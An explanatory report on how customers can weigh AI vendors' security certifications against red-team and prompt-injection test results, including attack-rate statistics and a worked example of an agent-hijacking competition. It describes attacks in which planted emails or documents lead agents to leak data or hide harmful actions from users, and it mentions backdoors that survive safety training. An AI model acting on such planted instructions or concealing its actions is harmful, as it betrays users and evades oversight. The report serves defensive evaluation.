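# Adversarial robustness tests and security certifications as evidence about AI vendors

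## What security evidence does an AI vendor give its customers, and what is it meant to show?

AI vendors usually give their customers two kinds of security evidence. The first is the results of tests in which someone deliberately attacked the system. These tests measure adversarial robustness, which is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. The second is certificates or audit reports about how the vendor manages information security. These come from an older practice developed for ordinary software and data centres. Vendors often provide both kinds together, but a good result in one is weak evidence about the other.

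Suppose a company is considering an AI assistant that reads staff email and updates customer records. The vendor sends a SOC 2 report (an accountant's opinion on the vendor's security controls), certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 (a standard for managing information security) and ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for managing AI), and a summary of a red-teaming exercise, in which people or programs simulate attacks. The company wants to know whether a stranger could send an email that makes the assistant leak or corrupt customer records. All four documents could be accurate and still not show whether this is possible, for instance because the red team attacked a version of the assistant that had no mailbox. Singh (2026), in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, imagines a similar purchase: the vendor supplies its certificates, the customer's security team tries some queries and is satisfied,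 and weeks later an employee gets the assistant to reveal all its hidden instructions in casual conversation.

Assurance means good grounds for confidence that a stated claim about a system or company is true. The claim has to be specific enough to check, such as "testers planted instructions in 500 emails in May and the assistant followed none of them", rather than "the assistant is secure". The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is, and lists developers, deployers and specialist third parties among those who do this work.

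Audits also vary in how much assurance they provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. At the lowest level, a small team works for a few weeks, mostly through the model's programming interface, and largely accepts the company's statements. At the second level, auditors spend months, interview staff across departments and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. The top two levels aim to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that these two levels were not yet feasible and that current audits reached the lowest level at best. A customer therefore learns little from the words "independently assessed" in a sales document unless the vendor also states how long the assessors worked and what they could see.

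### Who produced the evidence, and what it is about

Some evidence comes from the vendor itself, mainly in the system card, a document that reports a model's safety and security tests and is published with the model. Its writers know the system well but have an interest in how it looks. Other evidence comes from evaluators the vendor pays, such as red-teaming firms. Vendors usually also pay the auditors for their SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, though professional rules constrain those auditors. Independent bodies, such as government institutes and university researchers, can test without the vendor's money. Customers can also run their own tests, using their own mailboxes and permissions.

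More independent evaluators tend to have less access to the systems they assess. Company statements rest on inside knowledge but lack an outsider's credibility, as Brundage and colleagues observe, while outsiders often cannot see enough to judge the risk. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that some system cards did not name the evaluators. Developers could also influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that drew on non-public information. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the case for more auditing. They also report that government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

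The same documents can also be sorted by their object, the thing they are evidence about. For the email assistant, the sorting looks like this:

| Object | Typical evidence | What the customer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The company's processes | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates | Whether the vendor has a procedure for finding and correcting security problems |
| The company's infrastructure | SOC 2 report, tests of servers and networks | How well the vendor guards the machines that store the email |
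| The model's behaviour | System card, red-team results for the model alone | How the model responds to hostile text under test conditions |
| The deployed product | Attack tests on the assistant with its tools, filters and permissions | Whether a hostile email can change a customer record |

*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for connecting ISO/IEC 42001 audits to technical checks on AI that controls physical equipment, makes a similar division. It separates a management system's audit records from evidence about components and running systems, and treats the two as complementary.

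A single document can fit more than one row. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends that companies run red teaming inside an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, so that internal audits use the test metrics and failures lead to corrective action. A certificate earned that way would be some evidence that the vendor tests its systems and acts on what it finds, but the customer would still have to ask for the test results.

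Neither kind of evidence has settled methods yet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. Of all the proposals, participants ranked specifications for rigorous red teaming second for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells both red teaming and auditing.

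### The attacks that are specific to AI

Attacks are usually named according to the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. It covers attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data, and leaves break-ins to servers and networks to older cybersecurity taxonomies. A vendor's certificates mainly concern those break-ins.

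A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a pupil might get an AI homework tutor to hand over the answers by presenting the request as a scene in a play. Jailbreaks are often a smaller worry in an office than in a product open to the public, because the users are employees whom the company can identify and discipline.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine their own instructions with untrusted text in one prompt, the input a language model receives. In direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction that conflicts with the application's. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants the instruction in a document, web page or email that the system later reads, and the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C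 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. Any outside email could carry a similar instruction to an email assistant. Vassilev and colleagues describe malicious emails that cause a model to forward private messages to the attacker or send similar malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

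Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself while a developer is building or updating the model. Developers collect text from a huge number of websites, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains listed in a public dataset and replace their contents. Spammers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails meant to train it to let their later messages through. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular word or phrase appears. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

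Private data extraction means getting a model to reveal information from its training data or from material an application has given it. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though sometimes for the wrong person. In another experiment, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A related attack, membership inference, tests whether a given record was in the training data. Confirming that it was can itself breach a patient's privacy if the data came from a study of people with a rare disease.

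A model can be stolen in two ways. An attacker can send it carefully chosen queries and work out details of its design or parameters from the answers, which NIST calls model extraction. Researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial language models this way. An attacker can also break into the provider's systems and copy the weights, the numbers that training produced. Brundage and colleagues point out that whoever holds stolen weights can run the model without the provider's filters and other safeguards. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is relevant to break-ins but much less so to theft by query.

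The oldest of these research problems is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to fool a classifier, a system that assigns things to categories. For example, small changes to a stop sign have led image classifiers to label it a speed limit sign. Evasion also matters to buyers of language models, because many vendors screen the model's inputs and outputs with a classifier, which an attacker can try to fool.

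### Why a patch does not settle the matter

SQL injection is a flaw in ordinary software that resembles prompt injection. Text that someone types into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the text to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats it as data whatever it contains. A tester who confirms that a form's text is always passed this way has ruled out SQL injection through that form.

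David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a cure. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside text as data, but neither method creates an enforced boundary inside the model.

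Testers cannot try every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages of twenty tokens. A database also accepts endless inputs, but parameterised queries give a reason why none of them will run as a command. Nobody has an equally strong argument about how a language model will respond to text it has not seen. If a developer trains the model against a known attack and it then passes a retest, the result covers only the wordings in the retest, and an attacker can look for others.

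There is also a theoretical reason for pessimism. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, even if training has made the behaviour rarer. But an attacker still has to find that prompt, so Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release, which can close off many lines of attack and make the rest take more resources than an attacker will commit. They recommend other measures as well, because tests show a model's weaknesses at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

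Much of an AI product is still ordinary code, and customers can get firmer evidence about that part. If the email assistant has no permission to send messages outside the company, no wording in an email can give it that permission, provided that the permission system works. David C recommends fixed limits like this and passes on a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from updating customer records while it handles a stranger's email, which is a large part of what the company wanted it to do. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a customer cannot accept the remaining risk.

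### Model provider, application provider, customer

A product like the email assistant is often the work of several organisations. A model provider trains the model. An application provider writes the instructions, connects the model to mail and customer records, and adds filters. The customer then decides whose mailboxes the assistant reads and which records it may change. Either provider may be the vendor, and sometimes one company fills both provider roles.

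If the red-team summary in the vendor's folder comes from the model provider, it describes the model in the provider's test set-up, and Brundage and colleagues explain why conclusions about the finished product do not follow. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm once an application lets it take a long series of actions with tools. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for choosing which model answers a request can also alter the product's behaviour while the model stays the same. Even a change that looks purely technical can matter. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a model that seemed harmless at full precision became harmful after quantisation, a common way of compressing a model to reduce its running costs.

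Evidence about the application provider does not cover the model provider either. Every certificate and test has a scope, meaning the products, versions, sites, controls and period it covers. The application provider's certificate will not normally cover the servers on which another company trained the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. The application provider can rarely make up for missing evidence by inspecting the model itself, because a backdoor in the weights is far harder to find than a flaw in readable source code.

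The last gap between the product tested and the product in use comes from the customer's own choices. A vendor may have tested the complete assistant, with its filters and tools, in a demonstration account where it could read email but change nothing. If a customer gives the assistant write access to the sales database and has it read mail sent to a public enquiries address, an attacker has more ways in and can do more damage.

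## How is an AI system's resistance to attack tested?

To test an AI system's resistance to attack, testers choose an attacker to imitate, attack a fixed version of the system, and count how often they succeed. Their choices can change the result more than tenfold, and testers still make most of those choices themselves. Work on an international specification for red teaming, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, began only in April 2025.

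### The attacker and the target

Testers start with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. For the email assistant, the goal might be to make it send a customer's record to an outside address. The attacker can email the staff but has no account on the system, knows which product the company uses but not its hidden instructions, and has a week to try. A former employee who knows the names of the assistant's tools would be a stronger attacker and might succeed where this one fails.

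Test results also depend on whether the attacker knows the defences. Shaw's *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) studies agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email and databases. Some attackers know only an agent's tools and general behaviour, while others also know its defences and write attacks to get past them. Shaw holds that only tests with the second kind of attacker can support a claim of robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how variants of known attacks regularly break published defences.

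The number of tries matters because an attack that fails once may work on the next try. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, that attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers allowed 25 tries at each, the average rose to 80%.

Testers then specify the exact model version, the system prompt (the application's standing instructions to the model), the tools and permissions, and which safeguards are on. Many published tests target a bare model. Testers reach it through the provider's programming interface and simulate any tools the scenario needs, which makes it easy to try the same attacks on several models. A test of the deployed product includes the product's filters, permissions and data, and sends attacks along the routes a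 real attacker would use, such as an email to a staff address. Results for the bare model therefore do not carry over to the product.

Testing an AI system also differs from a conventional penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a company's computer systems. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025) points out that ordinary software follows explicit rules and fails in repeatable ways, whereas an AI system's behaviour can vary from one run to the next. A penetration tester who finds a flaw can usually reproduce it and later confirm that the repair works, while someone testing a model usually measures how often an attack succeeds. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports the view that attacking a model with prompts is more like stress testing than traditional red teaming.

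A penetration test can include prompt injection, in which testers try to talk an AI system into breaking its own rules. *How a Penetration Test Builds Customer Trust & Strengthens ISO 42001 Certification* (Tomkiel, 2026) describes tests of AI agents that include it at Schellman, an audit firm that sells penetration tests. The testers also list the tools an agent can reach, try to reuse its login tokens, and check whether control of one tool opens the way to others. A customer who receives a penetration test report needs to check whether the testers attempted prompt injection.

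### Where the attacks come from

The cheapest source of evidence is a static test set. The popular AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank, and plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Anyone can rerun these tests, but developers can also train against them. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warns that good scores on fixed tests give a false sense of security. Zou co-founded Gray Swan, which sells attack testing, so he has an interest in this claim, but CAISI's results support it.

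CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then organised an expert red team, which developed new attacks using some tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on tasks it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

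Automated search is a cheaper way to look for new attacks. A program tries an attack, reads the response and revises its next attempt, or makes thousands of small variations. Some programs use a second language model to rewrite the attacks. Automated search can cover far more variations than people can, but the results depend heavily on the automated judge that determines which attempts worked.

Public competitions bring in many more people. In 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* collected 600,000 prompts from 2,800 participants. Zou reports that an earlier Gray Swan competition in 2025 drew more than 2 million chats and produced 60,000 violations of the rules set for the agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions particularly for models that already resist known static attacks.

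In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, often in a product already on sale. The company can learn about weaknesses that appear only in the live system. But researchers rarely report their failed attempts, so the company normally can't calculate what share of attacks succeed, and a low number of reports may only mean that few people tried.

| Source of attacks | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
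|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set | Low, mainly computing time | Known attacks | High |
| Automated search | Rises with the number of attempts | Many variations on the methods built into the program | Moderate, since each run may find different attacks |
| Expert red team | High, mainly skilled labour | A few goals in depth | Low, though testers can save and rerun the attacks |
| Public competition | Prizes, plus the work of building and judging scenarios | Many people's ideas, with uneven effort | Low, though organisers can save and rerun the attacks |
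| Bug bounty | A payment for each valid report, plus staff time | Whatever outsiders choose to try on the live product | Low |

In 2025, Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* priced commissioned red teaming at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Two vendors that both report "AI red teaming" may therefore have bought very different amounts of testing.

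### Running the attacks and defining success

The software that runs a test can fail without anyone noticing. Shaw audited a test of prompt injection against agents and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The test software planted an attack only if the scenario described the attack's location in one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack.

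The same test counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to look up an order in the customer database, and a planted instruction tells it to copy everyone's bank details from there. An assistant that ignores the instruction and looks up the order has still used the database, so the test would count it as hijacked. Shaw rescored recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. One model with an earlier reported rate of 62.8% had a rate of zero in the corrected test, although it had read the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks. The original test stored only percentages, so readers could not detect these errors from its published results. A vendor that keeps full logs can recheck its figures in this way.

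Even with sound software, testers have to define what counts as a successful attack. For a chatbot, they may count any answer that complies with a harmful request, or only an answer that could do real harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two automated classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody.

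For an agent, a successful attack can be defined by an action, such as sending a file to a stranger. Testers still have to decide how to score an agent that takes the action and then warns the user. Under the instructions for *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use outside tools, this is a successful attack because the attacker has already manipulated the agent. Gray Swan's competition generally treated it as a failed attack.

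### How judging errors move the result

People, rules or another AI model can decide whether each attack met the definition. People can handle unusual cases, but their time is expensive and they may lack the expertise to tell whether a piece of code or a historical claim is sound. Rules work well where the attack leaves a definite trace. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) relies on true-or-false checks of the agent's tool calls and sent emails. A model judges only free text, based on just the relevant passage, and the majority of its three answers decides the result.

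Other tests rely more on a model judge. In *LivePI* (2026), a single judge model reads the full log of each run together with evidence from automatic checks. Rules and models can catch different mistakes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors, rather than attacks, in the work of medical agents. Rules caught 71% of them, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

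Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of evaluator affects an attack's reported success rate. They ran one automated attack on two of Meta's small Llama models and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated evaluators. A human annotator put the success rates at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable and another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, partly because the second flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Changing the cutoff on one evaluator's five-point scale lowered the overall rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The human figures came from a single annotator, so they are more a reference point than the true rates.

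Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the test will report

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each system correctly. On the first system, the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks and mistakes 16% of failed attacks for successes, which produces a reported success rate of 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. The systems are equally vulnerable, so the gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

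False alarms matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures will give a measured rate of about 3.9%, and most of the attacks it counts as successes will have failed. A strict judge that raises no false alarms but misses half the successes will understate the rate, at 0.5%. A vendor can estimate both kinds of error by having people label a sample of the responses, including some that the judge marked as failed attacks.

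*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. When several judges agreed, they were still not reliably right. One attack that makes thousands of attempts looked the most successful until the researchers corrected for false alarms, and then it ranked last. But another automated judge had already flagged all the labelled responses as harmful, so the study shows how judges perform on difficult cases. A judge may do much better across a whole test in which most responses are plain refusals.

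### Ordinary use, repair and retest

An assistant that refuses every request will resist every attack, so testers also need to measure how well the system does its normal work. Shaw ran 43 attack scenarios and 52 ordinary tasks on a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Without any added defence, one attack succeeded. Shaw then added a second model to review each action before the agent took it. This did not improve security, and the share of ordinary tasks that failed rose to 11.5%. Another defence, which gave the agent only the tools that the user's request called for, stopped the one successful attack with little effect on normal work. One successful attack is too few to show which defence was better at stopping attacks.

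After a repair, testers rerun the saved attacks and the ordinary tasks on the new version. This can show that the repair stopped those attacks and left the product usable, but testers also need to look for new attacks.

### A worked example: Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition to test whether attackers could hijack AI agents without the user noticing. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The company published a summary on 18 March 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). The full account is the paper *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and UK AISI.

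The 13 models all came out in 2025 and included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, and models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta. Their developers have since released newer generations, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now.

The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox, and must use it to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit that email from its summary. The organisers excluded four of the scenarios from the final results because they belonged to a pilot round.

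Participants had more information than most real attackers would. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and which tools the agent had used, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. But they controlled only one piece of text and had a single turn to make it work. They could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The organisers gave the models random names so that participants would not favour or avoid a particular company.

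An attack normally succeeded only if it caused the harmful act and hid it from the user. A rule-based check compared the agent's actions with the target action. A model judge then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a cutoff of 7. One criterion required the reply not to reveal the attack, and some scenarios also required a false explanation. The organisers took the cutoff from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. According to the paper, seven scenarios used only the rule-based check, which does not examine the reply, although the blog post presents concealment as a condition of every success.

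The rule is practical because a user who sees a warning may be able to limit the damage, but it also lowers the reported rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the rule's conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, but its reply met the conditions in only about 24% of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, so it must have carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a customer whose main fear is a leaked file, because a later warning does not bring the file back.

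Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-using agents, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

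Dziemian and colleagues reasonably cite participants' extensive knowledge in calling their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to single-turn attacks. However, the rates also include every failed experiment, while a real attacker could choose only attacks that had already worked. The organisers tried something like this by rerunning a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on the models. The success rate was 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones. Some attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, and each attack ran only once in the competition.

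Several companies had a stake in the outcome. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring for AI agents. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design, and its models finished with the lowest rates. The random names partly protect against bias among the participants. The two government institutes received the full data and can rerun the tests.

The competition tested models rather than finished products. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run around their models, and most models ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models so that they can train against those attacks. If a vendor reports that a newer model resists the same attacks, the customer needs to know whether the developer used them in training.

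## What does an attack success rate mean?

Vendors use "attack success rate" for either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose testers prepare 50 scenarios for the email assistant, each with its own harmful goal, such as sending a customer's record to a stranger. They make 20 attempts at each, or 1,000 in all, and 30 attempts succeed, spread over 10 scenarios. The rate per attempt is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. The rate within 20 attempts is 10 out of 50, or 20%. A vendor could correctly report either figure.

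Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, since most published rates give the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked. In the literature they reviewed, the definition was often ambiguous and the calculation was often missing from the published code. A rate is therefore hard to use when it is reported without the number of attempts.

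### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If p is the same every time and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is

rate within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to work if it is repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

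Real systems do not follow the formula exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer current, but it is a useful example because results exist for one, ten and a hundred attempts. The figures come from a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), which Willison (2025) transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Gray Swan ran the test with attacks from one of its competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models.

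| Attempts | Reported rate | Formula with p = 4.7% | Mixture described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 65% |

The formula's estimate is a little too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred. The other four models in the chart show the same pattern. For example, attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 12.5% of the time with one attempt. The formula therefore gives 74% for ten attempts, but the reported figure was 60.7%.

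The gap arises because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 7.2% chance of succeeding in 65% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 35%. The average chance per attempt is still 4.7%, but after a hundred attempts nearly all the vulnerable scenarios have been breached, so the success rate levels off at 65%. The last column of the table shows this invented mixture, which comes close to the reported figures, though other mixtures would fit about as well. Using similar attempts has a similar effect, because when one fails, the others tend to fail too.

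Two products with the same attack success rate per attempt can therefore pose quite different risks. Suppose one product fails every time in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never in the others, while another fails 5% of the time in every scenario. Both have a rate of 5% at one attempt. After a hundred attempts at each scenario, attacks will have succeeded in 5% of scenarios for the first product and about 99% for the second. A customer might make the first product safe by switching off the features involved in those 5 scenarios, but this would do little for the second.

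Rankings can also change as the number of attempts grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two jailbreak methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate at one attempt overtook the other by the fifteenth. They also fitted a curve to the spread of difficulty across requests and used 100 attempts at each request to forecast the success rate at 1,000. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler forecasting method.

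Such forecasts depend on how success rates are assumed to vary across requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried the same kind of curve on a different attack and found that it did not fit. Some requests succeeded on almost every attempt, and many others never succeeded in a hundred attempts. If a customer is worried about a particular number of attempts, a success rate measured at that number is better evidence than one extrapolated from a smaller test.

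### What zero successes prove

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for all but small tests. A result of 0 out of 300 is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 1%, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts. Kaur (2026) reaches an equivalent result in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculating that a tester needs 299 prompts to have at most a 5% chance of passing a system with a 1% failure rate.

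The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

The bound depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker, an automated tool from Gray Swan called Shade, made up to 200 attempts at each scenario and revised its attacks as it went. With extended reasoning switched on, the attack success rate was zero. The other 200-attempt rates in the test were 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, all multiples of 1/14, so there were probably only 14 scenarios. Treating the zero result as 2,800 independent failed attempts gives an upper bound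 of 0.1%. But 200 attempts at one scenario are weak evidence about a different scenario. For the share of scenarios an attacker could break, the sample is 14 and the upper bound is about 19%.

The small number of scenarios also explains an odd result for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt from 14.2% to 9.1% but raised the rate within 200 attempts from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise means attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios instead of 12, which could easily be chance. A customer can spot this only if the vendor gives counts along with percentages.

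Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the benchmark and said it would develop stronger attacks. In February 2026 it published figures for a later model, Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface with extended reasoning. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The newer model may have been weaker in this setting, or the attacks may have been stronger, but in either case the earlier success rate of zero poorly predicted what a customer would find three months later.

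The bound also holds only for attacks like the ones in the sample. If three hundred crude attempts to hijack the email assistant all fail, a competent attacker's chances of success are still unknown.

Kaur instead asks how much a clean result should shift belief between two possibilities, a safer system and a riskier one. Suppose the safer system fails on 0.5% of prompts and the riskier one on 1%. The safer system is then ten times as likely to produce a clean run of 458 prompts. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, even 520 clean prompts barely help, because the riskier system would produce a clean run 77% as often as the safer one.

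Larger tests can provide stronger evidence, but better attacks usually do so with fewer resources. In another of Kaur's examples, an expert campaign breaks a risky system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failure by such a campaign is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 failed prompts from a fixed list that would break the risky system once per thousand prompts and the safe one once per two thousand. A campaign that would break both systems equally often provides no evidence, whatever its result. Kaur's rates are illustrative, but they suggest checking whether the attacks behind a vendor's reported success rate of zero have ever broken a comparable system. If they haven't, their failure against the vendor's system is only weak evidence that it is safe.

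### From a rate to a number of incidents

To estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year, a customer can multiply the rate per attempt by the number of hostile messages it expects, leaving out ordinary mail. If the email assistant receives 2,000 emails a year with planted instructions and follows the instructions in 0.5% of them, the customer should expect about 10 successful attacks. If the vendor reports 0 successes in 300 attempts, the expected number could be anywhere from 0 to about 20.

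Unlike the formula for k attempts, the multiplication still works when some attacks are much harder to resist than others, provided that the real mix of attacks matches the mix in the test. The two mixes often differ. Most hostile mail is probably cruder than an expert's work, so a red team's rate may overstate the damage from bulk attacks. A determined attacker who studies the company and tries again after each failure may do much better than the average. For that attacker, the rate within many attempts is more relevant.

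Some successful attacks also do more harm than others. Ten that make the assistant mark an email as read may matter less than one that copies the customer database, so separate counts for each goal are more useful than a single total. A low success rate can still leave a serious risk when an attack is easy to repeat. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats a 1% rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

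### When two vendors' rates can be compared

Published success rates for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 alone differ more than tenfold. Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time in coding tasks with extended reasoning on. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the rate was 0.5% for participants' attempts and 2.5% for the rerun of successful attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was 4.7%. These results don't contradict one another, because each measures something different. But if four vendors had each published one of these rates for their own product, a customer might easily have ranked the products by them.

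According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. First, the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Second, each test measures its quantity accurately. A large sample does not make up for failing either condition.

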